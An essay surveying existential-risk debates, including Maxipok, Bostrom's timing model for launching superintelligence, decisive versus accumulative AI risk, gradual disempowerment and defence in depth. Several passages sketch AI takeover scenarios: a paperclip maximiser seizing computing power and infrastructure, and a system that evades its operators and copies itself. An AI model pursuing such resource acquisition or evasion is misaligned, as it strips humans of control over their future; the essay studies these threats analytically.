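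The strict version of Maxipok may not be Bostrom's. He offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful without always being right. It should be judged by whether people do better following it than following the alternative in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which is to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". The world-government example shows that following Maxipok can lead to bad decisions, but not how often it would. Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on. The governments of the United States, China and Russia all want to avoid extinction, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last for ever.

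A cause with wide support is less likely to be neglected, so the next dollar spent on it may do less good. At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill noted that the American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American is worth over $1 trillion to the country. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but thought spending would increase as the risks became clearer, whereas almost nobody wants to pay for making good use of other star systems. Two participants doubted that a figure meant for ordinary safety decisions could support this calculation.

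MacAskill was also fairly optimistic that people could find practical ways to improve the very long run. He was at first very sceptical that work on AI takeover could achieve much, but dozens of organisations now work on that or on engineered pathogens. John suggested a less flattering, deliberately oversimplified view of trajectory changes as attempts by people with particular values to gain power over the long term. If so, they compete with everyone else who wants power, and may be less neglected than they look. He thought the best opportunities might be those that affect who has power only in the distant future, since few people compete for that.

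### Which threats move

In *Against Maxipok*, a short summary posted in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Preventing extinction still qualifies. The table shows how priorities might shift for someone who accepts their argument.

| Area | If only avoiding existential catastrophe counts | If the quality of surviving futures also counts |
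|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | A small but clear risk | Falls relative to the rest |
| Engineered pandemics | Near the top | Unclear, since a pandemic could weaken democracy or frighten countries into cooperating |
| AI alignment and control | At or near the top | Stays high, with more attention to who controls AI and what they do with it |
| Concentration of power | Important if it could lead to permanent and drastic tyranny | Rises, because milder permanent losses count too |
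| Space settlement | Mainly a safeguard against natural disasters | Rises, because the first division of territory may last |
| Digital minds (AI systems that may have experiences) | Important if their treatment could ruin the future | Rises, because every lasting improvement in their treatment counts |

Some of the proposals are quite ordinary. Governments could make major treaties, including those on space resources and the rights of digital minds, expire unless later generations renew them. They could ban countries and companies from claiming territory in space for now. They could also prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. Each proposal would delay a permanent decision or involve more people in making it, which is useful even to someone who doesn't know what the best future looks like.

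The two lists overlap more than one would expect from the argument. When another participant at Tremlett's symposium asked what people would do differently, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. Both extinction and bad lock-ins would be less likely if the transition to very powerful AI were slower and wiser, or if companies and governments understood the technology better. John thought survival alone would achieve little, but he was spending more of his own resources on extinction risk, partly because he did not want to die in his thirties.

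## Russian roulette or risky surgery: choosing the comparison

Whether a one-in-six chance of death is worth accepting depends on what a person could gain and what would happen if they declined. Someone with 40 years left who plays a round of Russian roulette loses almost seven of them on average and gets nothing in return. A heart patient with one year left gains almost sixteen years on average from an operation that kills one patient in six and gives the rest 20 years.

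Writers such as Hunt and Yampolskiy have described building AI that far surpasses people as riskier than Russian roulette. Ord likens his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk to the same game. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building such AI is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In Russian roulette, all the danger comes from playing. Bostrom instead compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, who will die soon without treatment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody does. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive is on course to follow. Other existential risks would also remain in a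 world without superintelligence.

### How a 97% risk can pass

The simplest model in the paper offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

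(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

At a risk of 97%, people can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than they would have had without the technology.

The result comes mostly from the 1,400 years that success would give people. Urgency matters little, because the average person in this calculation has 40 years left, while the heart patient has months. If success gave people 60 years instead, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. A discount rate of 3%, which makes each year count about 3% less than the one before, lowers the limit to about 44% even if everyone gets the full 1,400 years, because the long life is then worth less than twice as much as the short one.

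Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that he offers no clinical evidence that anyone could live that long.

### When to operate

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of a failed launch over time while people go on dying of other causes (ageing is the state risk here, and the launch is the transition risk). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date amounts to a rule that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

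(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the limit below which launching is better than waiting is 18.6%. At a risk of 50%, another year of work removes about five percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people die waiting, half of whom a launch would have killed anyway, so waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 10%, a year of work removes only one point, while more than 2% of people die waiting who would have survived a launch, so launching is better. A single round of Russian roulette carries a 16.7% risk, which is below the limit, so with these inputs an immediate launch would be justified at the same odds that make roulette insane.

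That result depends on a simplified, constant death rate of 1/40 a year, at which 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 62 million. Most people alive are young enough that their risk of dying is low now and rises later, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate in the formula, the limit falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and a world facing one-in-six odds should wait a little over nine years.

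The next table gives the best delay in several versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In every version, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
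| Future years discounted at 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years count for less in a long life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours delay because it shrinks the distant reward more than the danger of dying soon. A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but making that life a thousand times better would add little to this effect, because by then the main concern is surviving to see it. In the version in the last row, people who start at a risk of 50% or 80% should launch once the risk has fallen to about 21%.

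In the life-expectancy model, the best delay before launch is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. With an initial risk of 50%, people should launch at once if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, because such slow progress isn't worth waiting for. They should wait 9.4 years if it removes 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it removes 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone.

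#### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help them. He assumes that researchers would remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. On these assumptions, the best approach is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

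In one scenario, capability is ten years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. If people could choose the pace of development, the best plan would be to reach capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumed that progress would slow down at those points, so they are not findings about AI. If testing the real system taught researchers little, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it.

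The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate before launch. If developers had a capable system today with a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years at present death rates but 6.3 years if medicine had already cut them to the level expected after a successful launch. For a funder, this gives research on ageing a second use, since fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI. The surgery comparison makes this option easy to overlook because the patient's only choices are an operation or nothing. Bostrom discusses such a medical breakthrough, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is without superintelligence.

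People differ in how long they can wait. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to every life. Someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, but a child with 80 years left should accept no more than 20%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, would favour an earlier launch.

He doesn't propose a policy based on any of this. A badly designed pause could push development to less careful countries, create an oppressive enforcement system or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead taking extra precautions, but says that any current lead is a few months.

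### Whose lives count

Every version of the model uses what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Roberts's position also includes everyone who ever will exist. An impersonal perspective extends to all the generations that might come into existence. Bostrom left the analysis from that perspective for later, and according to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it "might never get done".

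The choice of comparison matters more than any number in the tables. In the surgery comparison, each living person is a patient with a fatal illness. Humanity as a whole has no such illness, because new people replace those who die, but a failed launch would kill everyone and leave no successors. On the person-affecting view, those deaths are the only loss.

Bostrom is best known for the opposite emphasis, on future generations, as in his 2013 calculation involving 10^16 future lives. If humanity could last a billion years, removing one percentage point of risk would add ten million years to its expected future, so a thousand-year delay to achieve this would be well worth it. On the person-affecting view, the same delay would be pointless because everyone who counts would die long before it ended.

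A small concern for later generations changes the advice considerably. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's life-expectancy model favours launching after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6%. That gives people a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for humanity's future, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

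### What the surgery comparison leaves out

The model gives the same score to two very different outcomes. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the 240 million who remain. Most people would call the second plan an atrocity, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's continuation has a reason to think the first plan is worse.

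When readers raised this, Bostrom replied that he did not mean the simplest model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that level, and his later models include more of what matters. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. That is a fair point about the lottery, but it is hard to reconcile with the surgery comparison. A surgeon acts on the patient, and a company that launched a system it thought had a 21% chance of killing everyone would also be acting, not just allowing technology to progress.

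Surgeons also need their patients' consent, and the mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs is useful whoever ought to decide about AI, just as it is useful to a patient who makes the final decision about surgery. This defends the calculation, but the comparison is still flawed because a patient who refuses surgery avoids its risks, while people who refused superintelligence would share the risk with everyone else.

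Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He thinks the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse would be worth a thousand-year life, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but only among those already alive. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people an earlier one for their parents', so he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out. He told critics that this wish belongs in the analysis he had set aside, and that the person-affecting view is one part of a more plausible morality, not his final position. He defended his approach by noting that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. But governments also plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste,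 which would make little sense if only existing people mattered.

Much of the anger is about how Bostrom presents his argument. He refers to "Existing People" in his subtitle and states the person-affecting view in his abstract, but he also writes, without qualification, that the appropriate analogy is surgery rather than roulette. Häggström calls the passage that limits the scope "a kind of deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged, and he fears that the paper will encourage AI executives to go faster. Häggström's summary, that Bostrom mostly favours rushing ahead, omits Bostrom's advice to pause before deployment.

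Bostrom conceded that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications. Futurism ran the headline "Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk We Have to Take". The headline omits a qualification that the article includes, in an exchange from Bostrom's interview with Steven Levy of *Wired*. Levy objected that after an AI catastrophe nobody else would ever be born. Bostrom replied that this had obviously concerned him, but that here he was asking what would be best for people who already exist.

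## Sudden events, slow accumulation and vulnerability

Ord's table of risks lists separate hazards and gives each its own probability of ending in an existential catastrophe. This resembles Russian roulette or risky surgery, where a single moment decides who lives. Many professional disaster researchers think this approach misses how catastrophes happen. In an essay on what effective altruists and forecasters could learn from risk analysts, Nathaniel Cooke imagines climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation driving a group of eco-terrorists to engineer several pathogens and release them at airports around the world. Governments are too dysfunctional to respond in time, and everyone dies. Cooke asks whether this should count as extinction from synthetic biology.

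A list of hazards would put these deaths under engineered pandemics, but bad government was just as necessary to the result if competent governments would have contained the outbreak. Cooke reports that many researchers would therefore ask how much each threat could add to the total risk, not whether it could cause extinction alone. These contributions needn't add up to 100%. If the catastrophe required the terrorists' motive, the pathogens and the failed response, removing any one would have prevented it, so each accounts for the whole risk.

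### One storm in three parts

Disaster researchers divide a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005, illustrates all three. The hazard is the damaging event, here the storm and the water it pushed ashore. Exposure means the people and systems within its reach. New Orleans lies between the Gulf of Mexico, Lake Pontchartrain and the Mississippi, and much of it is below sea level. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets the hazard do harm. Some floodwalls gave way at water levels they should have withstood, and many of the people who stayed had no car. About 80% of the city flooded, and more than a thousand people died across the region.

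The same hurricane would have killed nobody over an empty marsh, and far fewer people with sound floodwalls and enough buses for evacuation. Nobody could have stopped the storm, so the only way to prevent deaths was to reduce exposure and vulnerability.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, an article that first appeared in 2018, apply this division to humanity as a whole:

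existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Cooke warns that formulas like this show what risk consists of and are not meant for calculating it. Still, the product explains why a modest hazard can be disastrous in a fragile society. Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on hazards that could kill everyone on their own and given too little attention to the other two terms.

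One way to sort vulnerabilities is by how people came to have them. Some come with being alive, such as the constant need for food and air. Others come from neglect, such as having no defence against asteroids, or from carelessness, such as relying on a few staple crops. People also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. A nuclear force ready to launch on warning is more likely to start a war by accident, but its owners accept that risk because they want rivals to believe the force would be used.

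New Orleans also illustrates deliberate exposure. After Katrina, some people argued for abandoning the city, but the American government spent billions rebuilding it, knowing it would still be unsafe. Residents had reasons to return that were unrelated to survival. Liu and colleagues expect governments at every level to make similar choices, which better information about risk will not always change.

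### Boring apocalypses and unsexy risks

Liu and colleagues use "boring apocalypse" to mean a slow collapse that arises from many interacting problems and needs no spectacular hazard. They point out that past civilisations often declined this way, and that a small shock could destroy a civilisation that was already weak. If so, humanity might prevent a pandemic and a nuclear war but still succumb to social strife or the collapse of ecosystems a few decades later. A simple technical fix could make things worse by giving politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

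Protection against one threat can also increase another. Like Bostrom's freedom tags, AI surveillance could stop someone from engineering a pathogen but also strengthen a dictator. If the surveillance revealed where a country hid its nuclear weapons, that country might feel pressure to use them before an enemy destroyed them. A list that rated surveillance only by its effect on pandemics would leave out both of these dangers.

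It is less clear whether a boring apocalypse would be existential, since Europe eventually rebuilt after the fall of Rome. Liu and colleagues worry that a collapse could now spread everywhere because formerly separate civilisations have merged into one. But even if 99% of people died, about 80 million would be left, more than were alive when people built the first cities. A collapse that spreads quickly is not necessarily permanent, so anyone who calls it existential has to explain why the survivors could never recover.

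In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2019) distinguishes "sexy" from "unsexy" catastrophic risks to explain why slow risks get less attention. In Cooke's summary, sexy risks fit neatly into an academic field, as asteroid impacts fit into astronomy, strike suddenly and involve technology as the cause or the cure. Unsexy risks cut across fields, come mainly from human behaviour and build up so gradually that people change their idea of what is normal. They are hard to study and fund, and preventing them may require large changes in how people live.

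This might explain why people neglect some risks, but it doesn't show that those risks are more dangerous. Kuhlemann's main example, overpopulation, is also weak. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and the United Nations expects the population to peak this century at a little over ten billion. Climate change, another unsexy risk, attracts far more money than asteroids or hostile AI.

### Two routes to an AI catastrophe

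*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction among AI risks. Its decisive hypothesis is that one abrupt, overwhelming event causes an existential catastrophe. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms interact and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

Her decisive example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power because that is useful for almost any goal. The extra power makes it more capable, which helps it acquire still more, and it spreads through the factories, markets and energy grids that depend on computers. Nothing limits its growth the way a shortage of prey eventually limits a population of predators, and each step leaves people less able to stop it. Preventing the creation of a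 misaligned superintelligence would prevent everything that follows.

The accumulative example is set in 2040 and needs no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, governments spy on their citizens, and criminals use badly secured household devices to attack power and communication networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Unstable markets crash and people riot. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

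Each harm in this story disables a defence against another. A society with healthy politics could help people who had lost their jobs, and one that trusted public announcements could cope better with a blackout. Kasirzadeh calls this a loss of resilience, meaning society becomes less able to absorb a shock and correct itself. Eventually it crosses a threshold, and a disturbance it would once have survived brings it down.

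Her example is weaker than the hypothesis in two ways. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not a small disturbance, so much of the damage could come from the trigger rather than the years of decline before it. She also says little about why the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that past societies recovered by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid. Civilisation survived the pandemic, though, so it shows only how quickly trouble can spread.

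She quotes Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which seems to rule out accumulation. The disagreement may be partly about words. A society could decline for decades and still reach a decisive moment after which it could not recover. Priorities depend on whether preventing the last shock would have saved the society or only postponed its collapse.

Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risks through central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she wants regulators in many sectors to share data and look for harms that compound, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. On this view, research on disinformation, privacy and job losses is partly research on existential risk. She thinks compounding social harms deserve as much attention as the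 failures of superintelligent AI. Her argument supports giving these harms some attention, but equal attention would require evidence that the two routes are about equally dangerous or that work on the slower one takes unusually few resources.

### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow catastrophe in which society may never break down. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is less obvious, but they think it may matter more. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

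AI could remove that need. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that let faster and cheaper machines decide, and governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. States that depend on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies might be too. If it also had automated police, its citizens could no longer count on officers refusing to fire on a crowd. People as a whole could lose control in this way even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

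At first, people might be richer than ever but have less influence. Later, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain comfortable, because humanity could no longer choose its future.

Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, so they would have less power over it. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion, and the favourable laws they obtained could make them wealthier still.

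Kasirzadeh describes a society that suffers blackouts, crashes and riots, but the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* may run more smoothly than any before it, so a regulator looking for signs of collapse could miss the danger. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They also suggest limiting AI's autonomy and taxing its earnings, but see these mainly as stopgaps, partly because a country that adopted them alone could fall behind. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

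Both accounts may underestimate how strongly people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. In Kasirzadeh's account, for instance, citizens resist surveillance, but the only result is more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues at least explain why resistance might fail, since companies and states would gain power as ordinary people lost it. That explanation is more convincing for the later stages of the process than for the early ones, when workers and voters still have most of their influence.

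Jedlička also argues that expectations can change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom could start a major social conflict before that happens. This possibility makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but the conflict could itself do great harm.

### Sorting threats by mechanism

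Some frameworks list individual hazards but group them by how they would cause a catastrophe. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) sorts threats by which critical system they would push beyond its safe limits, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. A volcanic eruption and a nuclear war, which a list of hazards would treat separately, could both fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests. A funder who focuses on food production, the critical system in this case, may notice that crops able to grow in dim light would help with both.

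Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into stages. A catastrophe has to begin, grow to a global scale and then kill everyone who is left. The defences at these stages are prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction from a hazard is

P(it begins) × P(it becomes global, if it begins) × P(nobody survives, if it becomes global)

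The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe begins | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| It becomes global, if it begins | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody survives, if it becomes global | 1% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Extinction | 0.02% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Extinction after halving any one of the first three rows | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% |

Halving the chance that the pandemic begins lowers the first row by ten percentage points, while halving the chance that nobody survives lowers the third by only half a point, but both halve the risk of extinction. *Defense in depth*, an introductory entry on the model, notes that this depends on the layers multiplying. The comparison also leaves out how difficult each reduction would be. For hostile AI, halving the last row would require a way for people to survive in half of the cases where everyone would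 otherwise have died, which may be far harder than preventing the catastrophe.

The layers differ in value to someone who also cares about deaths short of extinction. If a global pandemic with survivors would kill a billion people, and we leave aside outbreaks that stay local, halving the chance that a pandemic begins would save about 10.7 million lives in expectation, because it also prevents disasters that humanity would survive. Halving the chance that nobody survives would save only about 0.7 million. Refuges and emergency food stores therefore look much better to someone who counts only extinction as the loss than to someone who counts all deaths.

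The same multiplication shows why a general weakness could matter so much. If bad government raised each of the three pandemic probabilities by half, to 30%, 15% and 1.5%, the risk of extinction would rise to 0.0675%, more than three times the original figure. This simple version of the accumulative argument doesn't depend on an unexplained threshold, but it assumes a distinct catastrophe that begins and spreads, so it fits gradual disempowerment poorly.

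Research on "polycrisis" examines how crises in several global systems become entangled. Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Global Polycrisis*, distinguish slow stresses, which make a system fragile, from fast triggers, which push it into crisis. One stress can weaken several systems, and a crisis in one system can spread to another, which can in turn make the first crisis worse. For example, Covid disrupted trade and strained public finances, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised food and energy prices in countries that were still recovering. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of attempts to list possible crises, describes a 2023 United Nations report that similarly looked for hazards that could set off global cascades when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. Most polycrises would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

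### Climate change as cause and contributor

Ord's low estimate for climate change covers its direct effects. On that framing, warming counts as an existential risk only if it could make the Earth uninhabitable or permanently ruin civilisation. Extreme heat could make outdoor work deadly in parts of the tropics, but people could still live and grow food in cooler places, so heat alone is very unlikely to cause extinction.

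*Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argues that scientists have paid too little attention to the worse outcomes of climate change, including its indirect effects. Climate change could contribute to war or the spread of disease, weaken many societies at once, or leave survivors less able to recover from another catastrophe. The paper notes that many places likely to face extreme heat already have fragile governments. A failed response can also spread the harm. After a heatwave ruined much of Russia's wheat in 2010, the government banned exports, which helped to raise prices in countries whose own harvests were fine. Several such failures in one year could cause famine far from the heat and increase tension between nuclear-armed states.

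Climate change's indirect effect could matter even if it is small. Ord's estimate of the direct risk adds 0.1 percentage points to his total of about 16.7%. Climate change would add the same amount indirectly if it made every other risk on his list 0.6% more likely, in relative terms. But AI accounts for most of his total, and there is no obvious way warming would make AI more dangerous. Without AI, the other risks would have to become about 1.5% more likely. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

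Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie argued in a published reply to *Climate Endgame* that climate research had, if anything, relied too heavily on extreme emissions scenarios that were no longer plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic climate risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study. Burgess and colleagues' criticism is strongest against forecasts of very high warming. It is weaker against the claim about indirect effects, because moderate warming could still be dangerous for a world with hostile governments and little spare food. But forecasting those effects depends on predicting politics, which is even harder than predicting emissions.

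Calling climate change a major contributor to existential risk wouldn't automatically make it a higher priority for funders. Governments and companies already spend well over a trillion dollars a year on clean energy and other climate measures, so another million would change little on average. This framing may be more useful for finding neglected work within the problem, such as plans for simultaneous harvest failures or agreements to keep food exports moving during a crisis.

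### How far the objection goes

Claims about interaction are hard to test because they can fit almost any outcome. If a society collapses after a small shock, proponents can say it was fragile, and if it survives, they can say the threshold is further away. Cooke reports that critics make a similar complaint about Normal Accident Theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that major accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. They call it vague and hard to measure. Kasirzadeh accepts that accumulative risk is difficult to quantify and suggests computer simulations, but a simulation can produce a collapse only because its designer made the connections strong enough.

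Almost anything can also count as a contributor. Poor schools, for example, could lead to worse voters, worse governments and a failed response to a pandemic. Liu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach can connect ordinary politics and economics to existential risk, but a funder who accepted every such connection could not choose among them. She needs to know how much reducing a contributor would lower the total risk, and what that would cost. Ord asks roughly this question about his risk factors, so his framework can already account for indirect causes. On the accumulative hypothesis, however, lesser harms could together be the catastrophe, rather than only making another one more likely.

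Liu and colleagues concede that general resilience would be nearly useless against a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. Stronger courts, spare grain and trustworthy news would help in most pandemics and wars, but probably not against a superintelligence that already controlled the world's infrastructure. Courts and journalists could still help earlier by making it harder for a company to build such a system recklessly. A funder who thinks most of the risk is decisive should judge resilience by this preventive effect.

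### Evidence that would separate the two hypotheses

The decisive and accumulative hypotheses could both be true of different threats, but they imply different patterns in the years before a catastrophe. If smaller harms are building up, shocks of a given size should do more damage as time passes, recovery should take longer, and failures should spread more often from one sector to another. Researchers could look for these changes in records of blackouts, cyberattacks, bank failures and poor harvests, after adjusting for population and wealth. Weather disasters kill far fewer people than they did a century ago, even though the population has roughly quadrupled. This is evidence against a general loss of resilience, but it is weak evidence about harms from new technologies.

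A decisive catastrophe might happen without such a decline. Showing that one actor or system could overcome defences that were working well would be better evidence for that hypothesis. In AI, this might be a system that could gain resources, evade its operators and copy itself faster than they could respond. In biology, it would be a pathogen so transmissible and lethal that good public health measures couldn't contain it. If every dangerous case depended on neglected defences, reducing vulnerability would deserve more of the funding.

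Gradual disempowerment needs a separate test because it could happen without a disaster or machines disobeying people first. A fall in labour's share of income would be a warning, but people could still own the companies and vote for higher taxes on them. It would be stronger evidence if large majorities repeatedly failed to change policies on issues where they used to get their way, while governments relied less on people's taxes and work. If voters or workers noticed the trend and reversed it, that would support Jedlička's objection.

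Historical collapses can help show whether small shocks bring down weakened societies, but researchers would have to include stressed societies that survived, or they would overestimate how dangerous fragility was. They would also need to ask how long recovery took and, where societies didn't recover, what prevented it. Simulations would be more convincing if their designers published predictions before a crisis, including which systems they expected to keep working, and then compared them with what happened.

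## Critical readings: values, authority and who is left out

Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, ask how a catastrophe would happen, while other critics ask whose values decide what counts as one and who gains power when governments accept the definition. These critics mostly read the founding texts on existential risk closely, above all Bostrom's, looking for assumptions in the definitions, examples and figures of speech.

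Close reading can expose an assumption, but it can't show how readers respond to it. For example, only an experiment could show whether people who read Bostrom's description of the world wars as "mere ripples" care less about preventing wars.

### The techno-utopian approach

The most systematic of these critiques came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp, later the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, was at a similar centre in Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that one framework dominates the study of existential risk. They call it the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs:

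- Transhumanism holds that there is value in people becoming more than human, for instance through altered bodies or digital minds.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, whoever has it and whether or not they exist yet.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the very long run.

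Together, these beliefs imply that the best future contains enormous numbers of enhanced beings spread across space, and that losing that future would be a disaster beyond comparison. Cremer and Kemp don't claim that every writer on existential risk holds all three beliefs.

Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years with roughly today's technology, that would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's list, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp say many people would reject the idea that these are morally equivalent. The list doesn't imply that they are, since two outcomes can belong to one class without being equally bad. But Maxipok makes no distinction between them, because its only criterion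 is the probability of avoiding the whole class.

Ord's definition is vaguer than Bostrom's. He writes of destroying humanity's potential and leaves people to work out during the Long Reflection what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that this is circular, because people can't know they have reached existential security until they know which losses would count as existential. They also think the vagueness hides values that Bostrom states openly. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares more about freedom or equality than technology might disagree.

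Values can also affect which remedies people consider. Ord thinks AI is the largest risk, yet *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp notice that the field is often more willing to stop dangerous research in biology. They suggest this may be because AI is central to the future these writers hope for, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. That could be true of some writers, but concern about losing humanity's long-term future doesn't rule out stopping AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares share that concern, and they want a global ban on superintelligence.

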